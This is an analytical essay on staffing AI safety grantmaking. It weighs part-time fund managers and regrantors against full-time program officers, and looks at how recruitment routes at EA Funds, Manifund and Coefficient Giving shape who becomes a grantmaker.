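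This is the nearest thing to a survey of willing candidates, but it is very small. One person chose the ten for their understanding of what that person considers the hard parts of alignment, and "many" could mean four or nine. People can also express interest in a regranting program without committing to anything. According to the same review, many of Manifund's best regrantors seemed inactive, including Thomas Larsen and Richard Ngo, who had exceptional technical understanding but hadn't made many grants. Someone replying for Manifund agreed that regrantors were less active than Manifund would like. Regrantors made many of their grants in the last months of the year, as the program was ending. Some people who would refuse a full-time job may therefore accept a part-time one and then do very little work.

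Habryka has described the same reluctance from a recruiter's side. He was almost certainly the "Oliver" in an exchange under a post about how little mainstream grantmaking experience AI safety funders have. He thought plenty of people were happy to advise grantmakers or to make grants for about ten hours a week, but very few qualified people wanted to do it full-time. A funder has to spend as long assessing a part-timer's judgement as a full-timer's, but gets about a quarter of the work and tends to lose the part-timer sooner. Habryka also thought that worries about self-dealing made it hard for funders to pay highly competitive salaries.

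The post, by someone who had built up the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked whether assessing part-timers saves any time. If a funder spends 40 hours finding someone, will that person do 100 hours of useful work, or only 20? At ten hours a week, a recruit works 40 hours in a month and about 500 in a year. A guest manager who works 50 hours in total contributes barely more time than the search took, before counting supervision. Hiring part-timers can therefore save time, but only if they stay.

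Many people do want to be grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring round drew more than 1,500 applications. The reluctance seems concentrated among experienced people, the same group that funds like the LTFF tried to recruit. Julian Hazell says he joined what was then Open Philanthropy partly because it was the only AI safety job open to him and he was running out of savings. Neither reason applies to a fund manager who already runs a research group.

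Hazell warns that staff grantmakers rarely get to study one question for months, and that their peers seldom find out which good grants were theirs. Part-timers can put up with both because their main job lets them study questions in depth and earns them public credit. They would give that up by taking a staff job.

### Parikh's case for part-time judgement

Parikh goes further and argues that part-time grantmaking can produce better judgement. He claims that a shortage of evaluators' hours is not the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He is more concerned with whether the field can notice important but underrated considerations and act on them decisively.

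In his view, full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this. They spend relatively little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they lose touch with what that work involves. They rarely understand any area deeply unless they spent many years in it beforehand, which makes it hard to commit to a promising idea that most people overlook or look down on. They are also slow to change course, partly because of past commitments to the community. And they have to seek out information, whereas a researcher can tell from the results when an approach has stopped working.

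The LTFF was built on this idea. It relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, though it made exceptions. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, its part-time staff usually included people actively working in AI safety, which doesn't rule out managers who weren't. Clara Collier, for example, worked at *Asterisk* magazine.

Habryka made a similar case in a 2026 conversation with Chen, published as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He doesn't think grantmaking benefits from specialisation, because specialists don't experience the work themselves. He attributes Coefficient Giving's earlier success to staff who also did research and published their ideas, such as Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, and thinks it has since stopped working that way. Chen mostly agreed, and said this was why he still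 liked regranting. If Habryka is right about those earlier years, another remedy besides part-time funds could be for a funder to give its program staff a day or two a week for their own research.

All three men have a stake in part-time grantmaking. Chen works on Manifund, and Habryka runs Lightcone Commons, where Parikh is an evaluator. But Parikh was EA Funds' only full-time employee in 2023, so he has some knowledge of the full-time job he criticises.

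If Parikh is right, part-timers who join a funder full-time gradually lose the deep understanding it hired them for. How quickly this happens is unclear, but his own argument suggests it may take a while, since he thinks such understanding usually comes from many years of earlier experience. Someone who joins after ten years of research would start with far more of it than the graduates Muehlhauser has hired, and might still have more five years later. His argument is therefore stronger against a whole career in grantmaking than against a few years on staff.

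Moving from 5 hours a week to 40 also gives a funder eight times as much of someone's time. Even if each hour became half as valuable, the funder would get four times as much value from that person. Parikh can reject this argument only because he doesn't think hours are the main constraint. The extra 35 hours a week add a great deal if a part-timer's value lies in getting through a queue of reasonable proposals, but may add little if it lies in two or three unusual ideas a year. The field would also lose 35 hours a week of whatever the person did before, which a funder may be tempted to ignore.

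### What full-time staff add

Another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented on Mendel's post that without him, the technical team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The commenter knew much less than Mendel about both areas. Mendel wrote better descriptions of what the team wanted to fund, so better proposals came in. He could also evaluate proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them to colleagues, which let the team fund a wider range of work. The commenter thought Mendel had obviously done more for these areas than he would have through his own research, since he had funded dozens of projects, many by capable researchers who would otherwise not have worked on AI safety.

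The team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. It had three grant investigators at the end of that period, so the 2025 total comes to about $47 million each. Mendel reports that the team thinks its grants have stayed about as good per dollar, but this is a self-assessment and he was recruiting at the time.

Mendel's case shows that a specialist can be extremely valuable in the first year, when their research experience is still fresh, but not whether they remain so by the fifth. He still reads papers, goes to conferences and talks to top researchers, but he doesn't get into much low-level technical detail day to day and doesn't expect to publish any papers in the foreseeable future. This is part of the loss of contact that Parikh worries about, although there is no sign yet that it has made Mendel's grants worse.

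Mendel also enjoys the job more than he expected. He used to work at random hours on whatever interested him, and now has a manager who keeps pushing him to take on bigger projects. He finds it motivating to meet people at conferences who wouldn't be there without his grants. So some researchers who rule out grantmaking may be wrong about how much they would like it. Part-time grantmakers are less likely to misjudge the grantmaking itself, because they have already done some.

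Bergal would answer the case for part-timers by saying they are hard to rely on. She thought even extremely conscientious people struggled to do fund work alongside a main job, especially without a real manager. The fund's average response time was 54 days, though a few very slow cases could raise it a lot. She also thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

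The loss of discussion is a bigger problem for Parikh's argument than the delays. If a fund's main advantage is the judgement of people with deep but narrow expertise, it needs them to challenge each other, and part-timers have little time for that. However, Bergal had no particular reason to think the grants themselves had got worse. Some of the trouble also came from tracking a separate deadline for each rolling application. Lightcone Commons also takes rolling applications but decides on them in batches, roughly every three months.

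The Transformative AI Fund chose full-time staff mainly to be fast and reliable. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it points out that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD. Its model is the Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it attributes mostly to Karolina Sarek going full-time and hiring a strong team. The successes it cites are an ambitious strategy and a lot of money raised, so the comparison shows little about whether full-time staff choose better grants. At its launch, the new fund gave no target for response times but promised a first report with figures before the end of 2026.

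Parikh doesn't really dispute this choice. He accepts that dedicated staff are a great help with small grants like the LTFF's and with coordinating operations, and he advises the new fund.

### Which grants suit part-timers

The case for full-time staff is therefore strongest for small first grants that come through open applications. Someone who needs $25,000 for a pilot project is often better off with a competent decision in three weeks than a better one in three months. There are also hundreds of these applications a year, more than a few busy researchers can handle.

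Parikh's argument fits early bets on unfamiliar technical ideas much better. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* highlights a late-2023 grant by a Manifund regrantor that gave the research group Timaeus its first funding and, in Richardson's view, sped up its work by months. The group wanted to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. A researcher who already understands such an idea may need only a few hours to decide whether to fund it, whereas a generalist might spend weeks and still defer to someone else. Manifund's own staff chose to highlight this success, so it shows that part-timers can make this kind of grant well but not how often they do.

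Large grant renewals need staff who can look into an organisation's finances and management and keep in touch with it for years. A part-timer who runs a similar organisation may also be judging a competitor or a friend.

New organisations are the hardest case because creating them takes both a lot of staff time and first-hand experience. Habryka has spent years telling people not to start incubators in areas where they have never produced anything valuable themselves, and much the same objection applies to a program officer who recruits founders without ever having founded anything. Part-timers who run organisations have the experience but lack the time. Hiring former founders as staff would solve both problems, and Coefficient Giving has hired one, Erin Robertson, who founded Arcadia Impact.

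For technical grants, a funder can get some of the benefit without persuading anyone to leave research. The post on mainstream grantmaking suggested hiring experienced grantmakers full-time to examine budgets and performance targets, and paying AI safety researchers to advise them part-time. Coefficient Giving could also give trusted researchers their own budgets to grant from. A Manifund staff member had vaguely heard that Coefficient Giving was exploring this. The people on plex's list might well accept, but Manifund's experience suggests that somebody at Coefficient Giving would have to keep sending them projects.

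## Whether the route narrows who becomes a program officer

If funders hired mainly from among part-time grantmakers, whoever picked the part-timers would largely decide who could become a program officer. Organisers tend to pick people they have heard of, so the route might exclude people outside their social networks. It might also exclude people without the spare time or money to take on a second job, and it might narrow the range of views if part-time grantmakers mostly agree about what needs funding. Open hiring for staff jobs can have the same faults, so the part-time route should be compared with open hiring as it works in practice.

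### The private search of 2021

EA Funds asked existing managers, trustees and other advisers to nominate candidates for the fund manager posts it filled in early 2021, and did not advertise the posts. It sent the job description to the nominees, who could suggest others. All 66 new applicants came through this process.

Jonas_ and SamDeere give several reasons for keeping the search private. Fund managers control large sums and see sensitive data, and EA Funds thought it would be considerably harder to judge whether it could trust people neither it nor its advisers knew. It also believed that managers with large networks did substantially better work. A public round would also have taken more effort from both the organisers and the applicants.

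The work tests gave this some support. Candidates recommended directly by EA Funds' contacts scored substantially better on average than those recommended by other candidates or community members. Reviewers marked most of the tests blind, so favouritism towards familiar names is unlikely to explain the difference. EA Funds' contacts could apparently spot ability, and a funder with little time for reviewing had good reason to start with their suggestions.

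But the scores don't show how people nobody approached would have done, because none of them took the tests. Even the weaker group, the second-hand nominees, came through the network. Complete strangers might have scored lower still. However, the organisers' own contacts may have known some of the second-hand nominees and chosen not to recommend them, in which case a stranger could easily have scored higher.

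Blind marking hides a candidate's name but not their way of writing. Someone who has spent years around effective altruism knows to give probabilities, estimate value per dollar and list their doubts. Those are useful habits for a grantmaker, but a capable outsider could learn them in a few weeks.

A network can also have better candidates on average and still leave out most of the good ones. As an invented example, suppose EA Funds had 30 nominees and could have attracted 600 strangers, and that the typical nominee was better than 69% of the strangers (half a standard deviation above their average). If only the top 2.3% of strangers were good enough to hire, about 14 of them would qualify, against two of the nominees. Reviewers would find good candidates about three times as often among the nominees (one in 15, against one in 44), but a private search would miss the 14 qualified strangers.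 In practice, some of the strangers who did well on a short test would have been lucky.

The organisers worried that relying too heavily on informal references could produce "echo-chamber effects", and that relying too heavily on the tests could penalise good people who were new to that kind of task. They balanced the two but weren't sure this was right.

This search doesn't seem to have brought Open Philanthropy anyone it would otherwise have overlooked. Bergal had already worked there, and Claire Zabel, who later supervised both Bergal and Daniel, helped choose the fund managers. Someone outside Zabel's circle might have had trouble getting either employer's attention.

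Manifund also invites people to become regrantors, but it makes more effort to invite a wide range of people. It considers where they live (its examples are the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London and China), what they work on and which of several competing AI companies employs them. It also accepts applications, and donors can nominate their own regrantors.

Manifund looks for regrantors with a record of spotting good people and projects early, which is easier to see in someone it already knows. Grantees often become regrantors, so a regrantor who funds an acquaintance may also be helping to choose a future regrantor. Manifund wants regrantors to fund people in their own networks because it expects each of them to know people the large funders don't. This widens access only if the regrantors don't all know the same people.

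### Kagan's criticism

Rebecca Kagan, the former LTFF manager, made the most direct criticism of this kind of recruitment in a comment on Bergal's 2023 post, *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*. She thought the fund had recruited "from too narrow of a pool" and that a fair number of people could do the job well.

She also thought the grants had become insular. Managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or guidance, so they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. This made it easy for the LTFF to fund effective altruists and rationalists, members of an overlapping community interested in better reasoning, but much less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere. New organisations with large budgets were also at a disadvantage because they take especially long to evaluate. Kagan saw the same tendency across effective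 altruist organisations but thought time pressure made it particularly severe at the LTFF.

Kagan's account deserves some weight because she saw this from the inside, but she gave no figures. A fund could check by having an outsider score applications with the names removed, then comparing how often its managers approved applicants they knew with how often they approved strangers with similar scores.

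She proposed hiring managers with more time and less expertise, but added that she hadn't done the hiring herself and might be wrong. Bergal had done it, and was sceptical. Evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought really good, or missed a serious problem with one they liked. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. This was making the queue longer, though she had hired the managers to shorten it. She was confident that a lower hiring bar would lead to worse grants, but she didn't know how much worse, or whether quicker decisions would make up for it.

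Caleb Parikh had drawn a similar lesson from hiring people he was less excited about. He had become less keen on hiring candidates who were close to the bar, but keener on creating junior positions and adding managers for them.

Another commenter described the grants programme at SoGive, a charity research group, where junior staff joined calls with applicants, wrote up notes and gave opinions, and senior experts came in only at key moments. When a junior wanted to reject an application, senior people rarely tried to revive it. The commenter concluded that common sense and a fresh perspective were often enough to find an application's weaknesses. But a senior person who mostly sees a junior's notes may not have the information to disagree, which was Bergal's worry. SoGive also had 26 applicants, whereas the LTFF had about 1,000 in a year.

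Hiring managers with less expertise is a poor substitute for recruiting more widely. A fund could hire an inexperienced graduate who already knows all its managers, and its grants would be as insular as before. It could also hire an expert from outside its network, such as from a university department where nobody has heard of the fund. Kagan's argument for more time is stronger, because managers with time to investigate strangers don't have to rely on friends' opinions. The LTFF's successor has followed that part of her advice by employing full-time staff.

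### Spare time and money

Before 2021, all the fund managers at EA Funds were volunteers. Working five hours a week adds up to 260 hours a year, worth $10,400 at the $40 an hour that EA Funds then began to offer. People with low incomes or children to look after are less able to do that much unpaid work. Some managers kept working unpaid even after the LTFF offered money, which only people who can live on their other income can do. One of them started accepting pay only after the fund began to take up more time than a job at Rethink Priorities.

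Pay doesn't give people more free time, though. EA Funds found that more experienced candidates typically had less time, and it struggled to decide how much experience to trade for availability.

To get inactive regrantors to make grants, a commenter on Bergal's post suggested requiring a deposit of, say, $2,000 for a $100,000 budget, which regrantors would get back after granting half the money. This might have worked, but it would also have discouraged people without $2,000 to spare from becoming regrantors.

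For some people, a paid part-time role is more accessible because they can find out whether they are good at grantmaking while keeping the salary that pays their mortgage. A staff job is better for people who don't already have a salary. For the 2026 round, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* lists pay of at least $151,800 at the lowest advertised level, remote work in many countries, and possible sponsorship for US work authorization. Julian Hazell needed the income when he joined the funder and could hardly have afforded to volunteer for a fund instead.

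Applying for staff jobs takes unpaid time too. If the 1,500 or more applicants in 2026 spent an average of three hours each, they put in at least 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and nearly all of them got nothing for it. This supports EA Funds' point that a private search saves effort. The unpaid roles probably narrowed who could take this route, but a paid role of a few hours a week may bring in people who can't risk leaving their jobs.

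### Outlook

EA Funds wanted a range of viewpoints on each of its teams, but found this especially hard to achieve at the Infrastructure Fund. It had received many more strong applications from longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, than from neartermists, who focus on people and animals living now or soon. One commenter said that everyone on the fund seemed to have strong ties to longtermism, and asked whether this should worry people who relied on the fund to support effective altruism as a whole.

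Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, agreed that the fund needed more variety. EA Funds had approached some more neartermists, and Ben Kuhn, the guest manager, worked on neartermist issues. But EA Funds still planned to choose people mostly for their performance in the hiring process, whatever their philosophical views. That is a reasonable way to judge applicants, but it doesn't affect who hears about the job. If longtermists mostly nominate other longtermists, the team will usually be longtermist even if every applicant is judged fairly.

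Almost all AI safety grantmakers think AI could cause a catastrophe, and Coefficient Giving wants applicants who are motivated to work on such risks. They may still disagree on important questions, such as whether research, lobbying or public campaigning would help most.

The LTFF's managers in 2021 knew mostly about AI and macrostrategy, the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. The fund relied on outside advice for other subjects, and it tentatively preferred to add longtermist generalists rather than specialists. The published biographies of its three regular managers mention research, software and trading, but no work in government or political campaigning. A team like that could turn down a good political project because nobody on it can judge the quality of a campaign, even if the team has no bias against politics.

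Coefficient Giving's 2026 advert targeted gaps like these. Its governance team wanted people with experience in government or at think tanks, an expert in building political coalitions, and a China specialist fluent in Mandarin. Part-time funds can also recruit for missing expertise, but an employer that relies on them for candidates is limited to the mix of people those funds happened to choose.

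### Coefficient Giving's open round

Anyone could apply to Coefficient Giving in 2026. Its forum announcement described more than ten openings across five teams, one of which worked on biosecurity. Most of the jobs didn't require deep technical expertise, and the announcement encouraged people who were unsure of their qualifications to apply. With ten openings, 1,500 applications would be 150 per job.

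Yet Luke Muehlhauser had extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied. He also wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving routinely finishes rounds with fewer hires than it had planned. The number of people it hired in this round is unconfirmed.

The selection criteria give insiders an advantage. Familiarity with the field of catastrophic risks comes first on the general list of criteria. The capacity-building team particularly wanted people with direct experience in AI safety, biosecurity or "related research and nonprofit communities", and the Short Timelines team wanted a fairly deep and broad understanding of AI strategy. According to the rejection email, candidates who stood out had "meaningful prior exposure" to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. Hazell, who did a lot of hiring at Coefficient Giving, says that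 grantmakers come from all kinds of backgrounds, but he would have loved more applications from "high-context AI safety people".

Still, Coefficient Giving's preference for insiders is weaker than EA Funds' was in 2021. A person can learn about AI safety from public writing without knowing anyone in the field. Coefficient Giving asked for people who would be excited to develop a broad professional network, whereas EA Funds preferred people who already had one.

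Open hiring can also favour people with prestigious degrees. In September 2026 a commenter, Jenna Parr, pointed out that the four early-career hires Muehlhauser had named all went to Harvard or Oxford, and thought other new graduates should know this before judging their own chances. At least three of the four (Levin, Brewer and Hazell) had earlier ties to AI safety or effective altruism. Muehlhauser recalled these four in a comment, so they aren't a fair sample of his hires, but they show that a very junior applicant can already have connections in the field.

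### The high bar

Robi Rahman asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but only if the runner-up was above its bar for overall "fit for the role". He said it kept that bar high partly because managers' time was scarce.

Several commenters found this unconvincing. The commenter another-anon-do-gooder didn't think busy managers justified leaving millions of dollars unspent, and suspected that some people simply liked belonging to a "talent-dense" organisation. AnonSoothsayer thought "fit" was often an excuse for arbitrary choices and strongly doubted that there were fewer than ten qualified applicants for each role. If funders expected 1,000 hours of previous work in AI safety, AnonSoothsayer wanted them to say so before people wasted their time. VeryJerry suggested hiring slightly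 weaker candidates, and later proposed setting a bar and picking at random from everyone above it.

Random selection wouldn't solve a shortage of people above the bar. Rahman's later suggestion of hiring more managers more directly addresses the reason Muehlhauser gave, though good managers may be just as hard to find. Coefficient Giving was already trying to hire more managers. The 2026 advert was for roles including program officers who might manage several people and two chiefs of staff who would manage grantmakers.

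Bergal's experience at the LTFF partly supports Muehlhauser's view, since weaker evaluators took up her time. But she was a part-time chair, and a funder with full-time managers should be better able to train people. The number of applications doesn't settle the argument, because 1,500 applicants could include five suitable people or fifty. Following people who narrowly missed a job at Coefficient Giving and became grantmakers elsewhere would be more useful. If they did about as well as the people Coefficient Giving hired, its bar would be too high or its tests too unreliable.

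A high bar can also favour insiders without any prejudice, because the funder knows more about them. Suppose insiders and strangers are equally able on average and vary equally, and the funder hires anyone it expects to be at least one standard deviation above average. For strangers it has only a short assessment, whose results correlate with ability at 0.5. For insiders it also has references and years of published work, which raise the correlation to 0.8. A stranger then has to score two standard deviations above average for the funder's best estimate to reach the bar, and 2.3% of strangers will. An insider has to score only 1.25 standard deviations above average on the combined evidence, and 10.6% will. The funder would therefore hire insiders at more than four times the rate of strangers.

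The correlations are made up, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact values. It suggests that part-time grantmaking could widen access, because a fund would get to know a stranger who made grants for it for six months. But funds would have to give some of their part-time places to people they don't know. Another commenter, Peter Slattery, suggested that Coefficient Giving approach exceptionally good forecasters, because it could use their public records to assess their judgement even if none of its staff had met them.

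Coefficient Giving has some reason to look beyond the people it knows. Muehlhauser says much of his team's success in creating organisations has come from finding founders outside its immediate networks. He gives no numbers, and founders aren't grantmakers, but his experience counts against the idea that a funder's contacts will already have found the best people.

### How much difference the route makes

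Even a very narrow route has little effect on a funder's staff if few people use it. Suppose 10% of staff come from part-time grantmaking and 20% of them are outsiders, meaning people who had not previously worked in AI safety or effective altruism. If 40% of all other hires are outsiders, the share among the whole staff is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 40% = 38%

The part-time route has lowered the share of outsiders among staff by about 1.7 percentage points. This is the proportion of staff who used the route multiplied by the difference in the share of outsiders between those who used it and those who didn't. The estimate uses a sample of 24 current and former Coefficient Giving staff, 8% of whom had used the route. In a group of that size, the reduction amounts to less than half a person. If the route had let in no outsiders, the reduction would still be only 3.3 points.

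The 20% and 40% are only illustrative, but the careers of the 24 allow a rough check. Judging by their biographies, perhaps five of the 22 who were not known to be part-time grantmakers (23%) had mainly worked elsewhere before joining the funder: Ed Williams, Will Henshall, Abbey Chaver, Noah Topper and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan. Neither Bergal nor Daniel was an outsider, so including them lowers the share to five in 24, or 21%. Some of the five may have had connections that their biographies don't mention. If so, the 22 included even fewer outsiders, and the part-time route narrowed the staff by less.

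The effect could have been larger in the past, but the sample is too small to rely on. Of the four people in the group who joined in 2021 or 2022, two had been part-time grantmakers. At a rate of 50%, the reduction in the example would be ten points.

The calculation also assumes that each part-time grantmaker takes a job that would otherwise have gone to someone from the general mix of applicants. If Coefficient Giving would have left the post empty, as Muehlhauser says often happens, hiring a part-timer lowers the percentage of outsiders without taking a job from any outsider.

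A head count may understate the influence of people who are promoted. Daniel is now a senior program officer, and people at that level may lead a small team or run a whole program area. If senior staff tend to hire people like themselves, a slight narrowing early on could grow.

Even so, a funder that wants more outsiders on its staff should look first at its ordinary hiring. In the example with the 8% backward rate, making the part-time route as open as the others would raise the share of outsiders by 1.7 points. Raising their share among all other hires from 40% to 45% would add 4.6 points.
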